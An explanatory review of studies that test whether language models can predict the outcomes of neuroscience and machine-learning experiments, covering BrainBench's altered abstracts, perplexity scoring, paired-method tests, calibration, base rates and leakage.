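# Language models as predictors of research results, compared with human experts

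## What a test of research prediction asks and how it is scored

Outcome prediction means stating an experiment's result from its description alone. Scientists do this informally whenever they decide which studies deserve their money and time. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it too, and whether they are more accurate than specialists. The two central tests, one from neuroscience and one from machine learning, involve rather different tasks.

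*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes the neuroscience test, BrainBench, which is built from abstracts, the short summaries that open scientific papers. Each question shows two versions of one abstract: the published text and an altered copy with the same background and methods but a different finding. The test-taker has to pick the version with the true result. An alteration might swap the roles of two brain regions or change "decreases" to "increases". A sample edit in the instructions changes enhanced long-term potentiation (a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons) to impaired long-term potentiation. The altered version has to stay coherent so that test-takers can't identify it by spotting a contradiction.

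The machine-learning question asks which of two methods scores higher. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The question describes two jailbreaking methods and asks which has the higher attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. An idea pair consists of two competing methods for the same research goal, with a label showing which scored higher when researchers ran both. Which method scores higher often changes from one benchmark (a standard set of test problems) to the next, so Wen and colleagues label as the winner the method that scored higher on more benchmarks. They drop ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

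### Prediction, recall and opinion

Most tests of language models measure what Luo and colleagues call backward-looking ability. Their example is a student who recalls a fact about the Gettysburg Address from a history lesson. A forward-looking question requires a prediction, as when a table-tennis fan uses what she knows of the players and how they have played so far that day to predict who will win the next set. She may be wrong because she knows too little or because a breeze moves the ball. More study can correct only the first kind of error. Chance also affects experiments, so even the best possible predictor would miss some questions.

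Language models tend to blend many sources into statements that no source contains. Luo and colleagues also argue that this tendency, which makes citations unreliable, is useful for prediction because it combines many noisy findings.

Whether a question tests prediction depends on both the question and the test-taker. A model whose training text stops in 2022 must predict the result in a 2023 abstract, but a model trained a year later may only need to recall it. Leakage is any route by which the answer, or text that reveals it, reaches the predictor.

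Predicting outcomes also differs from rating an idea's novelty or excitement, which is how many systems that generate research ideas choose among them. Reviewers may never agree on how exciting an idea is, but anyone with the equipment can run two methods and see which scores higher. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that an idea can be novel and well argued and still fail.

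Predicting research results is most similar to forecasting world events, such as elections or wars, and Wen and colleagues describe their task as a type of forecasting. But an election has a known date and nobody can hold it early to learn the result, whereas researchers can run an experiment to find out, and a good prediction may save them the expense. Skill at one task does not necessarily carry over to the other. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites evidence that AI already beats humans at forecasting geopolitical events, but treats its accuracy on research results as unknown and tests it separately, using 3,068 forecasting targets from 39 papers. The models work from plans that economists registered in advance, and the results came out after the models' training data ended.

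### How a language model learns, and what researchers add

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts its weights (internal numbers, often billions of them) to make the token that actually followed more probable. The model learns patterns from the text this way, without anyone entering facts one by one. If thousands of papers describe damage to some brain region and then report memory loss, the model comes to put high probability on words for memory loss after a similar description.

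The same probabilities give a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, called perplexity. For a text of *t* tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*t*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it) ).

A model that gave every token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the text is less surprising to the model. Luo and colleagues compute the perplexity of each version of an abstract separately and count the one with lower perplexity as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. Wen and colleagues put both methods into one prompt and ask the model to choose between them.

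A model's knowledge cut-off is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. In the BrainBench study, Luo and colleagues list a cut-off of September 2022 for Llama 2, and the test abstracts date from 2023. They list Mistral's cut-off as unknown. Wen and colleagues use GPT-4.1's cut-off, 1 June 2024, and require at least one method in each test pair to be newer than that.

The simplest experiment uses a model as its developer released it. Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a task. Wen and colleagues fine-tune GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older idea pairs with known winners. Luo and colleagues use the term slightly differently, for further training on neuroscience articles rather than solved questions. In retrieval, a program searches for relevant papers and gives the model their text before it answers, without changing the model's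 weights. Retrieval can introduce leakage because the search could find the paper that reports the result, so Wen and colleagues restrict it to papers from before the cut-off.

### Three forms of answer

The simplest kind of answer is a choice between two options, scored by pairwise accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so both Wen and colleagues and Mule and colleagues ask about every pair twice, with the order reversed, and give credit only if the model picks the right idea both times. A model that always takes the first option then scores zero. One that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average, and one that picks an idea at random and sticks with it scores 50%. Mule and colleagues put chance at 25%, while Wen and colleagues describe off-the-shelf models that score around 50% as no better than random guessing.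 Both baselines are valid, but a score of 50% is twice chance under the first and equal to chance under the second.

A probability gives more information than a choice. The usual check on probabilities is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the predictor is right. Of a hundred answers given at 70% confidence, for example, about seventy should be correct. Calibration alone is not enough, because a predictor that assigns 50% every time is perfectly calibrated on evenly balanced questions but gives no information about which outcomes are more likely.

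Studies of research prediction often check only whether accuracy rises with confidence. Luo and colleagues measure the model's confidence by the gap in perplexity between the two versions, sort the questions into 20 bins by the size of that gap, and find higher accuracy in the more confident bins. Because a perplexity gap is not a probability, this result does not show that any stated percentage is right.

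*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result from 405 questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Human experts and models rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The two studies differ in both their questions and how they measure confidence, so it is hard to say which difference matters more. Luo and colleagues do warn, though, that asking a model in words may give less reliable judgments than reading its probabilities. A model that is right 20% of the time may still be worth consulting if a laboratory can tell which of its predictions are likely to be right.

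*SciPredict* also uses three answer formats. Some questions are multiple choice, some require a written answer that graders mark against a list of criteria, and some require a number, which counts as correct if it falls within an accepted range. Accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions, lower on written answers, and lowest on numerical ones.

Marking a number right or wrong throws away how close it came. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, keep that information. They showed five models a machine-learning task, a working program with its score, and a proposed change to the program, and asked what the new score would be. Scores on different tasks have different units, so they express each change in standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread of outcomes on that task. Now picture a chart with one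 dot per idea, the actual change running across and the predicted change running up, and the best-fitting straight line through the dots. Two numbers summarise it:

- R² measures how closely the dots follow the line. It is 1 if they all lie on it and 0 if predictions and outcomes have no straight-line relation.
- The slope measures how fast the predicted change grows as the actual change grows. At 1, the two grow at the same rate.

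A test of prediction needs to report both R² and slope. A predictor that always gave exactly a tenth of the true change would rank every idea correctly and have an R² of 1, but its slope would be 0.1 because it greatly understates the size of each change. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49 and a slope of 0.61, so an actual improvement of 2 standard deviations corresponded to a predicted improvement of about 1.2. Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues calculate that the idea a predictor ranks first yields, on average, √R² times the gain from the best available idea, or about 70% of that gain for Opus 5.5.

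They read the slope as a sign that models underestimate large changes, but a low slope can also arise without bias. A forecaster who knows nothing should predict the average for every idea, which gives a slope of 0, and one who knows a little should stay fairly close to the average. The reverse slope, of actual change against predicted change, is R² divided by the first slope, 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. So when Opus 5.5 predicted a big change, the actual change was on average somewhat smaller. This may bring the result closer to that of *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), where predictions correlated strongly with the real effects in 70 survey experiments but overestimated their size.

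The same Opus 5.5 predictions gave the right direction, better or worse, for 82% of ideas, which sounds much more impressive than an R² of 0.49. A two-way score counts a prediction as correct even if the model predicted a trivial gain and the actual gain was large.

### What a score has to beat

Accuracy means little without the base rate, which is how often each answer is correct in the set of questions. Suppose the newer method wins in 80% of the idea pairs in a test. Someone who knows only which method is newer can score 80% by always choosing it, so a model that scores 78% has done worse than this simple rule.

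In real collections of pairs, the newer idea also tends to win. In the test set of Mule and colleagues, counting each pair in both orders, the newer idea won 964 times and the older 370 times, while in 404 cases the two came from the same year. Always choosing the newer idea would get 72% of the pairs from different years right, and about 67% of all pairs with an arbitrary pick for the rest. GPT-5 without fine-tuning scored 61.1%, below this rule. The small model that Mule and colleagues fine-tuned scored 77.1%, about ten points above it. They removed dates from the descriptions so that a model could not simply read off which idea was newer, but the wording may still hint at it. A shortcut is a feature of how the questions were made that gives away answers without knowledge of the science.

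Newer methods win partly because fields improve and partly because researchers choose what to compare their own methods with. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) examines papers on one family of techniques for choosing a model's input variables. The new method's win rate over its rivals ranged from 33.3% to 100% across the papers and was generally higher in those with fewer datasets and fewer rivals. Each BrainBench question pairs a true abstract with an altered copy of it, so the choice is not between a newer and an older method.

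The base rate for predicting the direction of a change depends on how often changes help. The rates Bansal and colleagues report imply that roughly 43% of their ideas improved the score, so always answering "worse" would have been right at most 57% of the time, well below 82%.

Numerical predictions need a similar comparison. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, scores models by their average error in predicting the results of 1,173 machine-learning experiments. Repeating the last score from the same series of experiments gives an error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gives 0.561, so a model shows skill only if its error is below 0.561. Some error is unavoidable because rerunning an experiment with a different random starting point changes its result. From 24 experiments run nine times each, *TasteVal* estimates that any predictor would still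 have an error of about 0.211. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they cannot say how much of the unexplained half of the variance was predictable.

Three questions remain. The first is what the studies found when they compared models with an expert baseline, meaning the accuracy of human specialists answering the same questions under stated rules. The second is whether those findings are sound or result from leakage, shortcuts or an unfair comparison. The third is whether such predictions help in choosing experiments for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Measurable results in that field are often only proxies for the outcome researchers care about. For example, a model can have a low attack success rate on three benchmarks and still be unsafe.

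## Testing with altered abstracts in neuroscience

All 300 BrainBench questions come from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote 200 by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the other 100. Luo and colleagues take their main results from the handwritten questions and use the GPT-4 set as a check. They chose neuroscience partly because its results should be hard for people to predict. Thousands of papers may be relevant to a single study, many of them report noisy results that may not replicate, and the field's methods range from brain imaging to gene modification.

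### Writing an altered abstract

More than thirty of the paper's co-authors wrote the 200 questions. Each started from a published abstract, left the background and methods alone, and made the smallest changes that would alter the main result. GPT-4 worked from written instructions that followed the same principles, and Luo and colleagues publish these in full. The main rules are:

- The writer has to change every later sentence that depends on the result. If one sentence now reports an increase and the next still mentions "this decrease", the contradiction gives away the answer.
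- The new result has to be false. Suppose an abstract on learning reports activity in the hippocampus. Replacing it with the striatum, another brain region, might produce a true statement, because the striatum may also have been active and the abstract may simply not mention it.
- The changes have to affect the main findings, and all of them.
- Finding the original should take knowledge of neuroscience, so general reasoning should not be enough.

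GPT-4 broke these rules often enough that its instructions end with a list of its past mistakes. It had edited opening sentences, altered findings that were not statistically significant, and written results that conflicted with the abstract's conclusion. Human experts and GPT-4 then checked the questions. Eight of GPT-4's 100 alterations matched a human-made version word for word.

One test question, which Luo and colleagues label abstract 40, differs between its two versions in eight places. Five of the differences are "lower" versus "higher", and the other three are "slower" versus "faster", "worse" versus "better", and the prefix "hypo" versus "hyper". A human test-taker selects all the wording of one version with a single click, so they only have to decide whether the study found the lower, slower, worse pattern or its opposite.

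Some questions change more than the direction of a result. In abstract 37, the pairs of alternative wordings include "palatability" and "diversity", and "chemogenetic" and "electrophysiological". Chemogenetics controls neurons with engineered receptors, while electrophysiology measures their electrical activity, so this question doesn't seem to strictly follow the rule against changing the methods.

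The two-option format also leaves out some possible outcomes. The false finding is often the reverse of the true one, but a scientist planning an experiment would also want to know the chance of finding no effect. Luo and colleagues see the binary choice as an early step and suggest that later systems could generate several possible results and estimate how likely each one is.

### Scoring by perplexity

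The perplexity of a text can also be written as a product of token probabilities, which makes it easier to work out by hand:

perplexity = ( *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ )^(−1/*t*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. Luo and colleagues count the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice.

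Consider an invented abstract of only four tokens, "Lesions impaired spatial memory", and an altered copy that reads "Lesions improved spatial memory". A model might assign these probabilities:

| Token | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| impaired / improved | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| spatial | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| memory | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| Perplexity | 3.98 | 7.07 |

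The original has the lower perplexity, so the model gets this question right. The word "memory" has a different probability in each column because a token's probability depends on the tokens before it. An altered result can therefore change the probabilities of later, unaltered words, which also count towards the perplexity.

In a real abstract the gap is usually much smaller, because the few altered words are averaged with hundreds of identical ones. If an alteration makes a 300-token abstract eight times less probable, its perplexity rises by only about 0.7%, for example from 8 to about 8.06. The model's choice still counts as correct if the original abstract has the lower perplexity, however small the gap.

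Each version of the abstract follows a short prompt that describes the model as an expert neuroscientist. The model processes the two versions separately, so their order can't affect its choice. Random guessing would score 50%.

Luo and colleagues also tracked how the difference in perplexity between the two versions changes over the course of an abstract. On abstract 40, Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, gave the correct version the lower perplexity at the first altered word, but gave the altered version the lower perplexity about halfway through. The last altered pair, "hypo" and "hyper", reversed this again, so the model's final answer was correct.

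The model favoured the correct version on 71% of the abstracts at the first altered token and on 83% by the end. It moved from wrong to right on 20% and from right to wrong on 8%. So the words after the first alteration matter considerably, although many of them are also altered. Accuracy fell sharply when Luo and colleagues gave models single altered sentences without the rest of the abstract.

### Accuracy of the models and the experts

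The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy, the human experts averaged 63.4%, and every model beat the experts. Luo and colleagues recruited the experts online, and 171 of them gave 1,011 usable answers to the hand-made questions, or about five per question. When the researchers counted only answers from the fifth of respondents who rated their own expertise highest on each question, accuracy rose to 66.2%, still about 15 points below the models' average.

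Luo and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 20 points for the models' lead over human experts. This interval reflects differences among the models, but a different set of 200 abstracts might also have produced a larger or smaller lead. Roughly allowing for the limited number of questions and human answers widens the interval to about 12 to 24 points. The lead is therefore well beyond chance, but a difference of two or three points between two models is weak evidence that one is better, because a single model's score on 200 questions has a standard error of nearly three points.

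The 200 questions are divided among the journal's five sections: 75 in behavioural and cognitive neuroscience, 51 in systems and circuits, 25 in neurobiology of disease, 25 in cellular and molecular neuroscience, and 24 in development, plasticity and repair. Each model beat the experts in all five. But some sections have only about 25 questions, so BrainBench can't reliably show which parts of neuroscience are easier for models to predict.

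The models' lead over the experts was smaller on the 100 questions that GPT-4 wrote, with a confidence interval of 8 to 13 points. So the size of the lead depends on how the false alternative is written, even when the abstracts come from the same journal and year.

The models belong to four families released between November 2022 and September 2023: Galactica, Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral. They range from about 7 billion to 180 billion weights, yet the smallest did about as well as the largest. To find out where accuracy starts to fall, Luo and colleagues tested some even smaller models:

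| Test-taker | Number of weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 63.4% |
| GPT-2, trained only on neuroscience | 124 million | 63% |
| GPT-2, trained only on neuroscience | 774 million | 72% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | 82.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 83% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by later standards, yet its smallest version matched the experts after training only on neuroscience papers. This makes the experts' 63.4% look less impressive as a standard. It seems a model can reach that score by learning patterns in the field's writing, whether or not it could explain any of the results.

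Luo and colleagues attribute Phi-3's high score to the quality of its training data. However, Phi-3 came out in April 2024, after the journal had published all the test abstracts, so its score is weaker evidence of prediction than the older models' scores.

It is unclear why accuracy levels off above 7 billion weights. The remaining questions may be close to unpredictable, because the experiments were noisy or the altered result was just as plausible as the true one. Or the models may lack the same knowledge because they learned from similar text. Both explanations fit the results from 2022 and 2023 models. Newer models would improve very little on this test if the first is right, but could improve a lot if the second is.

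Models tuned for conversation did worse than their base models. Across six pairs, the confidence interval for the drop is 2 to 4 points. Luo and colleagues suspect that conversational training hinders scientific inference. The scoring method could also explain the drop. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts published prose, and conversational training shifts the model's probabilities towards the style of a helpful reply, so a chat model might know just as much neuroscience and still score lower.

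### Which questions were hard

Question difficulty for models was only weakly related to question difficulty for human experts. Luo and colleagues ranked the 200 questions by difficulty for each model, using the perplexity of the altered version minus that of the original. For people, they used the share of experts who answered correctly. They compared the rankings with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.75 between two models and 0.15 between a model and the experts.

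Part of that difference comes from measurement noise. About five people answered each question, so a couple of lucky guesses could make a hard question look easy, and such noise pulls a correlation towards zero. But it can't plausibly explain the whole difference, because random error would have to make up about 96% of the variation in the human scores to shrink a true correlation of 0.75 to 0.15. The GPT-4 questions showed a similar pattern, with average correlations of 0.83 between models and 0.27 between models and experts.

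The models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so their 15 successes are weaker evidence than 15 independent successes would be. For the same reason, combining predictions from several models would probably improve little on the prediction of one.

The low agreement with people is more useful, because if a model and a neuroscientist make different mistakes, their combined answers could be more accurate than either's alone. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues test this on the 100 GPT-4 questions in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. They chose that set because the gap in accuracy between people and models was smaller there, and a large gap can leave the less accurate side with nothing to contribute. According to Luo and colleagues, the combined judgments outperformed either alone. The people in the BrainBench study therefore had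 information that the models' perplexities didn't capture, even though they were less accurate than the models.

### BrainGPT

Luo and colleagues also tested whether further training on neuroscience papers would help. They collected 332,807 abstracts and 123,085 full articles published in 100 journals between 2002 and 2022, a total of 1.3 billion tokens. They used 90% of the tokens to further train Mistral-7B and the rest for validation, and named the resulting model BrainGPT.

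They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheaper alternative to adjusting all of a model's weights. Most of these weights sit in large grids of numbers, called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* unchanged and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thinner matrices, *B* and *A*. For an input *x*, and leaving out a constant that scales the correction, the output changes from *Wx* to

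*Wx* + *BAx*.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 256 and *A* is 256 by 4,096, together they hold about 2.1 million, an eighth as many. The dimension they share, 256 here and in BrainGPT, is the rank of the correction. BrainGPT's corrections add about 629 million weights, roughly 8% of the number in Mistral-7B. Each of the two passes through the data took about 65 processor-hours, so training took less than a day and a half in total on the four chips Luo and colleagues used.

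Luo and colleagues show that accuracy rose from 83% to 86% after training, a gain of six correct answers out of 200. They describe the improvement as significant, but their test compares the perplexity of only the correct abstracts before and after training. That perplexity fell substantially, but the perplexity of the altered abstracts probably fell too, since they share nearly all their wording with the originals and the *Journal of Neuroscience* is one of the 100 journals in the training data. The test therefore does not show that the model got better at telling the correct and altered versions apart.

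A direct test would count the questions that BrainGPT and Mistral answered differently. If BrainGPT corrected six of Mistral's errors and made no new ones, chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If it corrected ten and introduced four, the net gain would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Luo and colleagues do not report these counts. The 3-point gain is best treated as a promising result that needs testing on more questions, and the low cost of the training makes it easy to try again.

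### What "calibrated" means in this study

Luo and colleagues describe both the models and the experts as calibrated, meaning only that accuracy rises with confidence. Every model showed this trend across 20 groups of questions sorted by perplexity gap. Each group has only ten questions, so one answer changes its accuracy by 10 percentage points, and the overall trend is more reliable than any one group's accuracy.

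A predictor can meet this weaker standard even if its stated probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose a model gave 99% confidence on half the questions and got 90% of them right, and gave 90% confidence on the other half and got 70% right. It would pass the BrainBench check because its accuracy rises with its confidence. But its error rate would be 10% instead of the implied 1% on the first half, and 30% instead of 10% on the second.

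The human results illustrate the difference. The experts rated their confidence on a slider that recorded values from 1 to 100. Luo and colleagues fitted a curve relating these values to the chance of a correct answer. Its published coefficients, which are rounded, imply a chance of about 51% at the bottom of the slider and 73% at the top. Accuracy rose with confidence, as the weaker meaning requires, but someone who took a setting of 100 to mean certainty would greatly overestimate the experts' accuracy. However, the slider's labels ran only from "lower" to "higher" and did not mention probability.

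A test like this can yield a language model's implied probability that an abstract is the original. In the four-token example, the model assigns the original text ten times the probability of the altered one. If exactly one of them is real and both were equally likely to be real beforehand, the model's implied probability for the original is 10/11, or about 91%. A researcher could collect all the questions with an implied probability near 91% and check whether the model got about 91% of them right. Luo and colleagues don't report this comparison. They did fit curves relating each model's perplexity gaps to its chance of being correct, but they use these to show that the relationship is positive.

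A laboratory can pick out the safest predictions with a reliable ranking alone, but it needs actual probabilities to weigh the cost of an experiment against its chance of success.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published BrainBench results for language models released in 2025 or 2026. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) seems to be the most recent paper to reuse the test. It again uses small GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience text and finds that they rival or exceed the experts. It revisits an experiment from *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), in which some models were trained on text in reverse order. An unrelated test, also called *BrainBench* (2026), assesses how well AI systems analyse EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity).

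Luo and colleagues needed the models' weights to compute perplexities, so their method cannot be used on the many leading models whose weights companies keep private. A researcher could instead show such a model both abstracts and ask it to choose, but the score would not be directly comparable with the 2024 results.

Luo and colleagues proposed, but did not run, a test of whether a model predicts better if it reasons step by step before answering. They expect that it would not, because they think prediction in neuroscience depends on combining many weak and noisy signals. If prediction worked more like deduction, reasoning should help. The BrainBench results can't settle the question because perplexity scoring gives a model no chance to reason, but asking the model for its answer in words would allow the test.

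Any new run would also need new questions, since the training data of current models probably includes the 2023 papers. Luo and colleagues developed the GPT-4 procedure partly because writing questions by hand is slow, and researchers could use it to generate questions from abstracts published after a new model's cut-off.

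## Testing with pairs of competing machine-learning methods

Wen and colleagues consider choosing between two methods more realistic and harder than BrainBench. They call BrainBench easy because a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with only 7 billion weights scores above 80% on it. Their task is more realistic, since a researcher deciding what to run has only descriptions of the methods, not two possible results. But comparing the scores can't show which test is harder, because the two studies use different scoring rules.

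### From conference papers to labelled pairs

Wen and colleagues collected papers from ten conferences on natural language processing (NLP), machine learning, computer vision and robotics, mostly from the previous two years. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn the papers into questions:

1. The model screens out papers that don't report experiments on a method.
2. From each remaining paper it extracts the research goal, the methods compared and their scores, mainly from the results tables. It also writes a detailed summary of each method, with instructions not to mention any results.
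3. The pipeline pairs two methods only if the same paper reports scores for both.
4. The method that scored higher on more benchmarks becomes the winner.

Papers usually describe rival methods in a few lines, and sometimes unfavourably. Wen and colleagues therefore summarise each rival from the paper that introduced it. If they can't find that paper, they drop the rival.

Both methods in a pair come from the same paper because scores from different papers may not be comparable. Suppose two papers each report an efficient way to fine-tune a model, but one adjusts far more weights than the other. The difference in scores may then be due mostly to the number of weights adjusted rather than to the methods. Pairing within a paper avoids this problem, but researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, so a neutral laboratory might sometimes find that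 the other method scores higher.

The test pairs have 3.4 benchmarks on average and never fewer than three, so at least about 60% of them have exactly three. A method can win such a pair by two benchmarks to one, and a lead of a tenth of a point on a benchmark counts as much as a lead of ten. Taking a majority still removes some noise. If each benchmark independently had an 80% chance of favouring the better method, a majority of three would favour it about 90% of the time.

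The extraction made mistakes, so Wen and colleagues hired 16 students of computer science or electronic engineering to check the test questions against the original papers. The most common mistake was misreading whether a higher or lower score was better. For example, a high attack success rate is good in a paper proposing a jailbreak but bad in one proposing a defence. Other questions contained invented numbers, or included a method that the paper had deliberately given an unfair advantage to show the best achievable score.

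Students earned $5 for each question they checked. If a second student found an error, the first lost $3 and the second gained $3. Wen and colleagues ran four rounds of this cross-checking on random samples of 400 questions, and the share of wrong labels fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the last. With 2.5% of labels wrong, a perfect predictor would score about 97.5%, so labelling errors explain few of the best system's mistakes.

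The result was 1,585 test pairs, the same number as in the abstract Wen and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference. Nobody checked the 6,000 training pairs by hand. The first round of cross-checking found 11% of labels wrong even after one student had gone through the questions, so the error rate in the training pairs is probably above 11%.

### Searching for related papers

Wen and colleagues' system combines a program that retrieves papers with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that makes the prediction. In each round of retrieval, a language model reads the research goal, the two methods and the search findings so far, and decides whether it has enough information. If not, it writes a new query. A search engine returns 15 papers, the model summarises each one in relation to the query, and a further check discards the irrelevant ones.

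At least one of the two methods is newer than any paper the search is allowed to return, so the program can't find the comparison itself. It searches instead for similar methods or for the parts of the new one. For example, if a method combines confidence estimates with repeated revision of an answer, the program can search for how well each technique has worked on question answering.

Earlier systems mostly gave the model abstracts. Wen and colleagues used 600 test pairs to compare abstracts with summaries of whole papers, then used the full test to measure the effect of fine-tuning. All scores below follow their both-orders rule, which counts inconsistent answers as wrong.

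| System | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without retrieval (600 pairs) | 42.0% |
| GPT-4.1 with abstracts (600 pairs) | 38.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with whole papers (600 pairs) | 53.0% |
| GPT-4.1, not fine-tuned | 51.4% |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on winners | 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on its own reasoning, chosen at random | 48.0% |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on its own reasoning, chosen by a model | 47.8% |
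| GPT-3.5, not fine-tuned | 45.0% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on winners | 53.7% |

On 600 pairs, the small drop with abstracts could be chance, but the rise with whole papers is too large to be chance. Abstracts leave out details such as ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see how much it contributed. Wen and colleagues also found that abstracts made the model favour older methods, and that summaries of whole papers reduced this bias.

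### Learning from past winners

Fine-tuning made a much bigger difference than retrieval. Each training example gave GPT-4.1 the research goal, the two methods and the retrieved papers, followed by the winner, with no explanation of why it won. Accuracy rose from about 52% to 77%. With 1,585 questions, the margin of error is about 2 points either way, or somewhat more because several pairs can come from the same paper. On a subset of 45 NLP pairs, the system scored 64.4% and human experts scored 48.9%.

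GPT-3.5 gained far less from the same training. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better both because it reasons better and because it knows more recent research, as GPT-3.5's training data ends in September 2021, almost three years before GPT-4.1's. They also take GPT-3.5's small gain as evidence that the questions contain no trivial shortcut, but this only covers shortcuts simple enough for GPT-3.5 to learn, and a stronger model might pick up subtler ones.

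Wen and colleagues also tried to teach GPT-4.1 to reason before answering. They had the model reason through each training pair several times, discarded the attempts that picked the wrong winner, and fine-tuned it on one of the rest. This method has worked in mathematics, but here it did not improve the model. They suspect that the model's reasoning was poor, since it scored near chance before training. The filter would also have missed much of the poor reasoning, which leads to the correct answer about half the time when there are only two options, but rarely does in mathematics.

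### What a score near 50% means

Wen and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models such as OpenAI's reasoning model o3 were guessing, but whether they were depends on how often they changed their choice when the order of the two methods was reversed.

Let *c* be the consistency rate, which is the share of pairs where the model picks the same method in both orders. Let *a* be the share of these consistent choices that are right. Inconsistent pairs earn nothing, so

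score = *c* × *a*.

Now consider ordinary accuracy, the share of right answers when the model sees each pair in only one order, chosen at random. A model that changes its choice when the order changes must be right in one order and wrong in the other. Inconsistent pairs are therefore right half the time, and

ordinary accuracy = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*)/2.

The same ordinary accuracy can produce very different scores, and the same score can hide very different ordinary accuracies:

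| Invented test-taker | Consistent pairs (*c*) | Consistent choices that are right (*a*) | Score | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 0% | – | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin for every answer | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Tosses one coin per pair and keeps to it | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows half the answers, otherwise picks the first option | 50% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
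| Has a separate 72% chance of being right in each order | 60% | 87% | 52% | 72% |

The last three rows all have scores of about 50%, but only one describes a model that guesses. GPT-4.1's score of 51.4% before fine-tuning is compatible with any ordinary accuracy from 51.4% to 75.7%. Its accuracy would be 51.4% if it never changed its choice, and 75.7% if all its consistent choices were right. Wen and colleagues don't report the consistency rate, so we can't conclude from their results that the off-the-shelf models were guessing.

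High scores are much easier to interpret under this rule. A test-taker who guesses can't average more than 50%, however consistent the guesses are, so the fine-tuned model's 77% must reflect something it learned, whether about the science or about a shortcut in the questions. It is less clear how much fine-tuning improved the model's judgment. Its ordinary accuracy after fine-tuning lies between 77.0% and 88.5%, so the gain could be from 1 to 37 points. Both extremes are unlikely, but some of the 25-point rise in the score may come from the model learning to ignore the order of the methods.

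Scores below 50% are also ambiguous. GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without retrieval, perhaps because it was inconsistent. But a consistent preference for older methods would also lower the score, since newer methods usually win.

Ordinary accuracy is often more relevant to someone using the predictions. A laboratory that can afford only one of two experiments could ask the model about them in both orders, follow its answer if the two answers agree, and toss a coin if they don't. On average, the laboratory would pick the better experiment at a rate equal to the model's ordinary accuracy. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), choosing at random between two candidate programs scores 50%, so a score just above 50% in that study means something different from the same score in Wen and colleagues' test.

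### Pairs from public leaderboards

Mule and colleagues built a larger set of pairs and used it to train a much smaller model. They started with 1,918 NLP leaderboards from Papers with Code, a now-defunct website that ranked published methods on thousands of benchmarks. They ended up with 11,488 pairs, 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. As in the earlier study, a language model summarised each method from the paper that introduced it. The researchers checked the test summaries by hand and found that about 4% lacked important details and about 8% contained mistakes, which they corrected or removed.

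Each question names a single benchmark, which preserves differences between benchmarks that a majority vote over several would hide. For example, the Efficient Audio Transformer leads one sound-classification leaderboard but ranks much lower on another, and the fine-tuned models predicted both outcomes.

Most of the paired methods come from different papers, a kind of pairing that Wen and colleagues deliberately avoided. This is a drawback because an entry may top a leaderboard by using a larger model or more data, even if the method described in the summary contributed little.

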